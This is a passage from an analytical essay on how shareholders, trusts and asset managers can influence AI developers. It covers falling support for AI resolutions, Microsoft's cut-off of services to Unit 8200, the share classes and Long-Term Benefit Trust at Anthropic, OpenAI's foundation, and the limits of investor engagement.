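The larger fall, between 2024 and 2025, is harder to explain away. Average support depends partly on which companies receive the proposals. Assuming full turnout, a proposal backed by 30% of outside shareholders would win about 30% of the vote at Amazon, but 14% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta. By a rough count, Amazon received three of the seven AI-related proposals listed in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Big Tech & Human Rights* (2024), and two of the ten in 2026. A smaller share of proposals at Amazon would have lowered the average even if no investor had changed their mind.

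But support also fell at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote. The resolution on training data won 36.2% in December 2024 and 13.4% a year later (Microsoft, 2025). Support for resolutions on misinformation was also lower in the later vote, although the two votes were at different companies. Assuming full turnout, Meta's 17% in 2024 implies that about 44% of outside shareholders were in favour, and Alphabet's 9.3% in 2026 implies about 20%.

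Some investors turned against these requests, or at least stopped supporting them. Raimonde points to a US political backlash against environmental and social investing and to the retreat of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest asset managers. Neither has much to do with AI. Mishra found that support had fallen less sharply for AI-related proposals, apart from the few environmental ones, than for environmental and social proposals in general.

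Companies also attribute the lower support to the fact that they already publish what the filers want. If shareholders agreed, lower support could be a sign that the filers had succeeded. I would give this explanation more weight if support had fallen most at the companies that disclosed most, but nobody seems to have tested whether it did.

### What companies conceded

The clearest gains came from proposals that were withdrawn before a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO withdrew its resolutions at Comcast and at least one other company after they agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for Big Tech to report on human rights risks*. In these deals, the company avoids a public vote in exchange for a promise to the shareholder who filed the resolution. Microsoft's reported promise about future ballots came from a similar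 deal.

In Canada, the investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the government's voluntary code of conduct on AI. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* that shareholders voted the proposal down at nine of them and that MÉDAC withdrew it at others after talks. A withdrawal doesn't prove that the company signed anything. In McLauchlan's assessment, few AI proposals have led to meaningful action.

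The church pension plan's proposal on board oversight at Alphabet looks more like a response to the company's October 2025 board reorganisation than the cause of it. SEC API credits the proposal with moving the company before the vote, because Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee that month. But according to the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers were objecting to changes made in the same month, when Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its board committees.

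Investors filed a proposal at Alphabet on its AI Principles and board oversight in 2024. The following year, against its critics' wishes, Google replaced its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly.

Filers often say that the percentage of the vote matters less than the chance to warn other investors. Poole told Raimonde the same about the climate resolutions. That may be right, but it makes it hard to tell when a resolution has failed. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that used similar methods to hold banks and large emitters to their climate promises, judged itself by a stricter standard. It announced in May 2026 that it was closing, after concluding that investor pressure works only "at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action.

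### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, is the best candidate for a real change in conduct. Investors, employees and journalists had all pressed the company over its work for the Israeli military, so it is hard to tell whose pressure led to the decision.

Employees had been raising the risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the investors' latest proposal. In May 2025 Microsoft said internal and external reviews had found no evidence of misuse, but admitted it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Intelligence sources said the military had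 used phone calls stored there to prepare airstrikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. Microsoft ordered a second review and announced on 25 September that it had cut off the services involved.

Shareholders voted on 5 December, ten weeks after the September decision, so the votes can't have caused it. A proposal requesting a report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work won 26.3% of the vote, and another, about data centres in countries with poor human rights records, won 27.5%. The threat of a vote might have contributed to the decision. Sixty shareholders with about $80 million of stock had filed the first proposal, and Microsoft's filing deadline falls in early summer, so its managers probably knew a vote was coming when The Guardian published its story.

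There is much stronger evidence that journalists prompted Microsoft to act. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes an inquiry into specific allegations in The Guardian. The investors' 2026 proposal, published by the faith-based campaign group IPJC (2026), says that The Guardian identified the misuse and that Microsoft's own checks did not. Employees had warned Microsoft earlier, but the company acted only after the newspaper had published details that Microsoft could verify. Employees also protested that summer, and Microsoft fired four of the protesters. The protests may still have made the story harder to ignore.

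Investors can more plausibly claim credit for the tighter human rights controls that Microsoft announced on 4 June 2026, six months after the vote. The controls cover its work with national security agencies and include closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). They are close to what the resolution was about, and the timing fits. But they came out of an inquiry that Microsoft had begun before the vote and whose findings it had already promised to publish, so it might have done the same if the resolution had won only 5% support.

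At Meta in 2026, a resolution on human rights due diligence won about 14% of the outside votes, roughly half of Microsoft's total. The Guardian's findings may have won over Microsoft investors who would otherwise have sided with management. However, PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots* records 32% support for the data centre proposal at Microsoft in December 2024, so support for that proposal later fell despite a summer of bad publicity. Google has also faced investor resolutions and staff protests over its Israeli contract, but its founders can outvote all other shareholders, so comparing it with Microsoft doesn't show whether press exposure made the difference.

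Even the change at Microsoft may have had little effect on the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the investors, employees and journalists together only led the unit to change cloud suppliers.

The investors, now a larger group, have again asked for a report on whether Microsoft's checks work. The group consists of the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of stock. They say the June summary did not explain the inquiry's methods or specific findings and set no deadlines for the promised changes. Microsoft's shareholders vote on the request on 8 December 2026.

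## Who holds the votes at frontier developers

Shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon could replace their company's board if enough of them agreed. At the other large frontier developers, a founder, a few founders or a non-profit body can overrule everyone else. One of these developers is SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Its stock market listing this year concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

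| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove directors | What an outside holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; founders hold most of the votes for the other three | The trust for its four; founders' votes normally decide for the rest | Vote Class A shares, file resolutions, sue over the public benefit duty |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | Negotiate terms before investing; sue, but only with a very large stake |
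| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Musk, in effect | Vote or sell, but not outvote Musk |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; Page and Brin have about 53% of votes | Page and Brin, if they agree | File resolutions and vote |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of votes | Zuckerberg | File resolutions and vote |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, one vote per share | A majority of votes | File resolutions, vote directors out with others' help |
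| Amazon | Shareholders, one vote per share | A majority of votes | The same as at Microsoft |

Alphabet and Meta use dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic has five classes, two of which consist of a single share each.

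### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until November 2026. The company planned to give them extra votes partly to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The resulting Class F share belongs to a company owned by seven of the founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally and has no claim on profits. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares to the public does not reduce the founders' percentage (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

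Seven Anthropic founders decide by majority how to vote the company's Class F share. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. That could take a long time, because the founders can confidentially name ranked successors, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

The other special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees (up to five) elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. It announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original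 design, in which the trust could at first elect one of five directors and gained the right to elect more as time passed or the company raised more money.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company added the trust. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but did not make them answerable to anyone who would insist that they do so. The trustees can insist on it by choosing different directors. They do not run the company or decide when to release a model.

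The trust had the right to elect a majority of the directors, but in October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter of the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have given the trust's directors a majority by filling the empty seat.

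Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest owners, but they have no vote in these matters because they hold Class N shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that one of the financing agreements caps Amazon at 12%, so the cap may count shares on a different basis. Both companies also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their money. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights their shares do not, but that nobody has shown a supplier using those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

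### A safety resolution at Anthropic

Suppose a pension fund that bought Class A shares in the public offering wants Anthropic to publish an outside laboratory's findings two weeks before each model release. If Rule 14a-8 survives, the fund can file a resolution from November 2027, probably for the 2028 annual meeting. If everyone votes and holders of 60% of the Class A shares support the resolution, it gets 29.9% of the total vote (0.6 × 49.9%), and the founders can defeat it with the Class F share alone.

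The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 10% of the company's 17 billion or so shares in this way. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so the founders have at least 15% of Class A. That adds about 7 percentage points and gives them about 57% of the general vote. A resolution that they oppose would therefore need about 12%, 35% and 59% of everyone else's votes to qualify for a second, third and fourth attempt, somewhat more than if the founders had only their Class F votes.

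The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should slowly reduce the extra 7 points. But a founder who gives away shares does not always give up the votes. Rijo found two agreements under which Amodei permanently votes the shares of two charities.

The pension fund can still pass its resolution despite the founders' majority. If no four of the seven founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a resolution with 60% support among Class A shares gets 60% overall and passes. The fund therefore needs four founders to decline to vote against it, which is much easier to ask for than four votes in favour.

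Even then, the vote would only be advice to the board. Shareholders elsewhere can vote out directors who ignore such advice, but here the trust chooses four of the directors and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. The fund might do better to write to the trustees. They can't order the tests themselves, but the four directors they choose can if they vote together.

### An attempt to replace Anthropic's directors

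Investors who think the board is reckless and want to replace it can nominate rival candidates for the three seats that Class A and Class F elect together. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of these. If the founders vote the Class F share for the existing directors, the rivals lose even if every other shareholder backs them. If the founders backed the rivals too, the investors would still have only three of the seven seats.

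Only the trust can replace the other four directors. Investors have little leverage over the trustees, because the trustees own no shares and don't depend on shareholders for reappointment. Anthropic intended this independence. It also means the trustees could install four directors whom every large investor disliked, and those four could dismiss the chief executive.

It is less clear whether trustees would use that power against the founders, who helped select the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calling the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela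 Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees must tell the committee before they appoint a new trustee, but they don't need its consent.

Shareholders might instead try to abolish the trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. But Anthropic's original plan allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Critics complained for years that the company would not publish the exact terms. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026.

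If the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term. An investor who won every contested seat at one annual meeting would still have to win more at the next to gain a majority. If the trust's own share survived, the trust would still elect most of the board.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director. Microsoft had roughly 27% after the restructuring, but its shares do not let it choose the board.

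The restructuring needed the agreement of state attorneys general because they supervise charities. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. No shareholder of any other company in the table has a comparable right. Ordinarily, though, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release.

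Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. She worries that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is another; he attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

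The Foundation's stake also gives it a reason to hesitate before delaying an important model. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, which the Foundation plans to spend on charitable work. A long delay could cost it more than it would cost almost any investor. Anthropic's trustees would face no such loss if Anthropic delayed a model.

Outside investors can't file resolutions at OpenAI until it lists, which Altman has ruled out for 2026. A listing would let ordinary shareholders vote, but under the present structure they would not control the board. Prospective investors could still weaken the Foundation as a safeguard by offering a low price for shares. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI cannot list at a reasonable valuation because of its structure, it might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

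### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the public interest, but they generally have to justify it by its value to shareholders. The difference is clearest in a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. He argued that Musk's 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed their doubts about him against the price.

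The law also requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. The company must report its progress to shareholders at least every two years. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and the experts Ortutay consulted thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

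Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue over the harm, but can't ask a court to rule that the directors struck the wrong balance. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 shares. That is a thousand times the minimum holding for filing a shareholder resolution, but a pension fund could easily hold that many. OpenAI is unlisted, so the 2% test applies, and 2% is worth $25 billion at the latest valuation.

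A shareholder who qualifies to sue would still probably lose. The law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if at least some people of sound judgement would approve the decision. Releasing a model after four weeks of testing instead of eight would almost certainly be protected. Waiting the full eight weeks would be too, so a shareholder who wants faster profits would find it equally hard to sue over caution. The status therefore helps directors who already want to be careful more than it helps shareholders trying to make them careful.

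### November 2023 at OpenAI

Formal control of a board can confer much less power than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had complete legal authority over the business. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members.

Investors pressed OpenAI's board to take Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. After four days, Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

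In the test p × L > C, the directors faced a very large loss (L), because they would have had little left to govern without OpenAI's researchers. The company could not have replaced them within months. Microsoft's offer also raised p, since employees could leave without giving up their salaries or their access to computing power. The staff's complaint carried weight because they had somewhere to go, which fits Hirschman's point about exit.

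It is less clear how much credit investors deserve. Microsoft could not have threatened to hire away the company's staff if the employees had preferred to stay. But the employees also had a financial motive, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Money and loyalty both gave employees reason to threaten to leave, so nobody can say with confidence how much each mattered.

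The episode was also not a simple contest between profit and safety. Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on AI companies' governance, say that OpenAI combined a non-profit with a business because of concerns about AI safety, and that this structure caused friction on its board. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later found the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Still, a board that dismissed a chief executive over safety would have faced the same investors and staff.

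Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty. If the directors they chose dismissed Amodei, the staff might follow him, and the suppliers that own shares might side with him. The trustees would still have the legal right to choose four directors, just as OpenAI's board kept its legal right.

In early 2026, some of Anthropic's investors reportedly urged the company in private to calm its dispute with the Pentagon. The news reports, which relied largely on unnamed sources, described appeals for compromise, not threats to withhold money. They are weak evidence of investor power, but they suggest that some investors will lean toward compromise when a safeguard endangers revenue.

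### Whom the insulation protects

The case for shielding a developer from its shareholders is that those who expect to sell within a year or two have little reason to pay for safeguards against losses that may never come. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially strong at cybersecurity, and chose not to develop image and video generators. Shareholders with a majority might have objected to both decisions. However, Anthropic made them before the Class F share existed, so they don't show that founders need 50.1% of the vote to be careful.

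The same votes protect managers from investors who want more caution. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Zuckerberg could outvote those shareholders, so they had no means of forcing him to deal with the problem, and they now share the cost. Nobody can know whether Meta would have acted sooner if he had lacked that power.

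So far, founders' votes have blocked proposals for equal voting rights. They have rarely decided the outcome on demands for safer AI, because most outside shareholders opposed those too. The founders' veto could matter more if a serious accident turned investors in favour of stricter testing, since investors in Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX would need the consent of one or two people at each company.

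The answer therefore depends on whether the people in control are more cautious than the investors they can ignore, and that can change. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, but his successors may not agree with him, and the Class F share would give them the same protection. The trust is a better safeguard in this respect because its trustees can act against reckless founders as well as impatient shareholders. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent body.

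Investors seldom refuse to buy shares on such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with several share classes outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, and those with a single class fell 2.4 points short. The extra votes probably didn't cause the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them. An investor who refuses on principle may miss some of the best returns, while others buy the shares. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company told them in its prospectus that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

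## Private engagement by asset managers and pension funds

Investors can engage with a company even when they cannot outvote its founder. Engagement is private dialogue in which an investor asks a company to change something, backed by the possibility of a public vote or a sale of its shares. Asset managers, which invest other people's savings, do much of it, along with pension funds and state funds. In 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies. Little of what people say in such meetings becomes public, so most evidence about engagement comes from the investors who took part, and they have a reason to describe it as successful.

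### From a letter to a sale

Investors usually begin with the cheapest step and go further only if the company does not respond.

| Step | Cost to the investor | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | A few hours of staff time | Almost nothing, since it can ignore the letter |
| Meeting | Preparation and a specialist's time | A few hours of managers' time, and the risk of admitting a gap |
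| Written expectations | Weeks of research, but one document serves the whole portfolio | Little at first, though investors now have a standard to measure it against |
| Vote against directors | Goodwill, and perhaps access to managers | Embarrassment, and a risk to the directors' seats if no founder controls the vote |
| Co-filed resolution | Drafting, legal advice and a promise to keep the shares until the meeting | A written rebuttal, legal fees and a published result |
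| Public statement | Goodwill, and sometimes political criticism | Press coverage that customers, staff and regulators may notice |
| Sale | Any later gains, and the vote | Usually little, because someone else buys the shares |

Investors sometimes seek a private meeting after filing a shareholder resolution. In 2026, according to Nolan, the investors pressing Alphabet over governments' use of its technology requested a meeting after the company opposed their resolution. NBIM then announced that it would support them. The resolution won only 6% of all votes and less than a fifth of those cast by outside shareholders.

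An investor can take several of these steps with little result. The British asset manager Sarasin coordinated a collective letter to Alphabet's senior executives, voted against several directors in 2024 and supported resolutions on AI. Sarasin's *Shaping the future of ethical AI* reports that Alphabet responded with links to material on its AI principles, privacy practices and testing. Sending links takes a company almost no effort, and Alphabet's founders could re-elect the directors however Sarasin voted.

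A polite request works better if the company expects the investor to escalate when refused. NBIM's record gives companies little reason to expect this. It voted as boards recommended on 94% of resolutions in 2025, and it opposed directors over environmental or social risks at only 35 companies. A company that knows these figures will assign a quite low value to p, the chance that the investor carries out its threat, in the test p × L > C.

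### What investors have asked for

In August 2023, NBIM set out what it expects of companies on AI in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho. It holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It wants companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to give auditors or regulators enough information to check. It also asks for regular independent audits, and for extra controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks.

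These requests come closer to addressing catastrophic risk than any resolution has. But they don't specify who should audit a model, how often, or what the company should do if the model fails, so a developer could plausibly claim that it already complies. A year later Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief governance officer, said companies generally still needed to do more, especially to build competence on their boards (Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024)).

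Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) votes at Meta in 2026 show more clearly how it applies its expectations. It supported a request to assess how the company uses people's chatbot conversations. It opposed requests for reports on training data and on data centres' climate effects because it saw no significant gaps in how Meta managed or reported those risks. It withheld its vote from one director, John Elkann, who had missed too many meetings, and supported Mark Zuckerberg and the other ten.

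NBIM's votes at Microsoft in December 2025 were also split. It supported a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems, as Fouche and Adomaitis reported, but opposed one on whether Microsoft's human rights checks worked, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*. Six months later it supported a similar request about human rights checks at Meta. NBIM says it judges each proposal on its merits, which is reasonable but makes it hard for companies to predict how the fund will vote.

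NBIM has also become less likely to support sustainability proposals. It supported 73 in 2025, compared with 160 the year before, according to IPE (2026). Fewer proposals reached the ballot, but the share it supported also fell, from about 34% to 23%. NBIM attributes the decline to weaker proposals.

Other investors have published expectations. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) finds that British and European funds lead on AI, partly because their legal duties give them more room to consider social and environmental harm. It names NBIM, Legal & General and Railpen, which invests British railway workers' pensions. California's teachers' pension fund and Connecticut's state funds have focused more narrowly on AI's effects on work and the climate. EOS at Federated Hermes (2025), which engages with companies on behalf of other investors, wants them to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain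 how the algorithms work, give users choices and remove unintended bias.

Legal & General's asset manager, LGIM, worked with companies and policymakers in 2023 to ensure that AI develops safely, according to its *Active Ownership report 2023*. This description doesn't show what the work achieved. LGIM took a firmer approach to climate that year, applying voting sanctions to 342 companies under its climate pledge (LGIM, 2024). It could do something similar for AI by setting a minimum standard for testing and voting against directors at every developer that fell short.

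### What companies did in response

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social goals, has run an investor coalition on ethical AI since 2022. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, who together managed $11.3 trillion. It first asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Since 2024 it has also asked how companies put their principles into practice, including how they assess effects on human rights.

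The coalition got a response from 52 of 76 companies (68%), but only 31 agreed to meet, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The 52 include Alphabet and Amazon, which only acknowledged the investors' approach, but not Meta. Of the large US cloud companies, only Microsoft held a real dialogue, and it gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Makers of chips and telephone networks, which don't decide when to release a model, were far more willing to talk, so the 68% is a weak measure of how frontier developers responded.

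Investors may have had less influence on even the 19 sets of principles than it seems. Among 100 companies that the Alliance had tracked since 2020, the number with AI principles rose from 15 in 2021 to 30 by early 2023. But investors only began their outreach in September 2022, and ChatGPT's release two months later gave technology companies another reason to say something about AI. The Alliance reports that some companies privately credited the coalition. It found a correlation between being approached by investors and publishing principles, but it did not compare the approached companies with similar ones that investors had not contacted.

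Publishing principles is a small concession. By early 2026, 38% of major technology companies had principles, but none had disclosed the results of a human rights impact assessment, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*. The Alliance does credit Microsoft with publishing one after shareholders complained about its government contracts. That assessment gave investors more information than principles would have, but Microsoft's checks still failed to detect what Unit 8200 was doing on its cloud.

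The longest record of engagement on AI at a frontier developer concerns Alphabet. EOS at Federated Hermes began asking the company about AI and human rights in April 2018, according to *EOS Stewardship*. It wrote to the chair, supported a shareholder resolution and spoke at the 2019 annual meeting. EOS lists a 30-page paper on AI governance in January 2019 and improved tools for measuring fairness among the results. But thousands of Google employees were also protesting against a military AI contract in April 2018, and their protest may have done more to make the company explain itself.

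EOS's most concrete result came in November 2020, when Alphabet added civil and human rights to the duties of its audit committee. According to SHARE (2026), the Canadian non-profit that filed the church pension plan's resolution, Alphabet's October 2025 board reorganisation removed those duties and left no committee clearly responsible for human rights. Companies can withdraw voluntary concessions like this one when investor pressure weakens.

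### The three largest index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street matter more than any coalition because they have far more votes. They run index funds, which buy every company in a market index such as the S&P 500. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the three held about a fifth of the average S&P 500 company and cast about a quarter of the votes at its meetings. An index fund can't sell a company's shares over its conduct, so it has what Hirschman called voice but not exit.

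In December 2025, a shareholder resolution on Microsoft's human rights checks won 26.3% of the vote. If the three managers cast a quarter of all votes and opposed it, switching sides would have raised support to about 51%, a majority. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders would still have defeated a similar resolution.

The three rarely support such requests. Vanguard reported that it supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies in the year to June 2024, and BlackRock supported about 4% of nearly 500 worldwide. That year included the AI votes at Apple, Netflix, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, so Vanguard supported none of those proposals if it classed them as social. BlackRock says its support was low because many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. Both managers say they prefer to talk to companies privately, but outsiders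 can't check those talks.

Savers may disagree with the managers who invest their money. In a 2024 survey of 378 customers of PensionBee, a British pension provider, 72% wanted shareholders to use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI, according to FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI*. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds let savers direct the votes themselves in the year to June 2026, up from about 400. But only a little over 400,000 people had enrolled, so managers still decide nearly all the votes.

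US securities rules also limit what a large manager can say in a meeting. Anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it. Investors that do not seek to influence control of the company can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file Schedule 13D, which requires them to disclose their plans and recent trades and to update the information quickly. That would be a heavy burden for an index manager with stakes above 5% in many companies.

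In February 2025, SEC staff said an investor could lose the right to use the short form by pressuring managers to adopt a particular policy. One example was an investor that, even implicitly, conditions its support for directors on the company taking a specific step on a social or environmental issue. Investors may still explain their views and how those views affect their votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

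The guidance mainly restrains the investors with the most votes. BlackRock has 2.5% of Alphabet's total votes, according to SEC API, which works out at about 6% of its Class A shares, above the 5% threshold. NBIM owns only 1.2% of Meta's shares and has 0.5% of the votes (The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026)), so the guidance does not affect it there. Small investors can also speak freely unless they agree to act as a group, in which case the SEC adds their holdings together. A manager above 5% can still vote against a director, but it can no longer safely warn the company beforehand what would change its mind, so the company has much less reason to comply.

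Antitrust law adds another risk. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued all three managers, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. The managers deny it. If they jointly asked several AI developers to delay new models, they could face a similar claim.

### Pressure on proxy advisers

NBIM voted on 108,325 proposals in 2025, and few investors could study that many. Most investors buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the US market, so persuading one can move many votes. NBIM and other managers spent three years arguing for simpler executive pay, and in 2025 ISS changed its US policy to treat the pay plans they preferred more favourably. Nobody has won a comparable change on AI model testing.

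The route through proxy advisers may be closing. Critics object that two firms influence so many votes without owning the shares. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring proxy advisers to warn clients when their advice rests on anything other than shareholders' financial interests, but a federal judge blocked its enforcement against the two firms before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the advisers had broken competition law.

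Glass Lewis had already announced that in 2027 it would replace its single house recommendation with advice tailored to each client. JPMorgan's asset management arm said in January 2026 that it would stop using outside advisers for US votes and rely on its own AI tool. Campaigners will therefore have to persuade more investors one by one. Losing the house recommendation may have only a modest effect on AI resolutions, since Microsoft shareholders rejected the request for a report on military weapons even though Glass Lewis had supported it.

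### Evidence from other issues

The best-known study of private engagement, *Active Ownership* (Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, 2015), predates the AI resolutions. It uses one large asset manager's confidential records of 2,152 engagements with 613 US companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18% of them, on average about a year and a half after first contact. Success was more likely when a company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, and cooperation among investors helped on environmental and social issues.

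Over the year after first contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percentage points more than those of similar-sized companies. The difference was 7.1 points where engagement succeeded and statistically indistinguishable from zero where it failed, so even failed engagement did not appear to harm shareholders.

It is much harder to say that agreeing to the manager's requests made the companies more valuable, because the manager chose whom to approach and the companies chose whether to agree. A well-run company with rising profits may find it easier to agree, and its shares would have done well anyway. Some companies may have agreed to things they already planned to do. The records also come from a single manager strongly committed to responsible investment, so other managers might succeed less often.

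Both problems matter more for AI. Disclosing emissions or changing a board committee is a small concession compared with holding back a model for four weeks while competitors release theirs. Most of the companies in the study also did not have a founder who could outvote all the other shareholders. An 18% success rate is therefore probably too optimistic for a request that would slow a frontier developer down.

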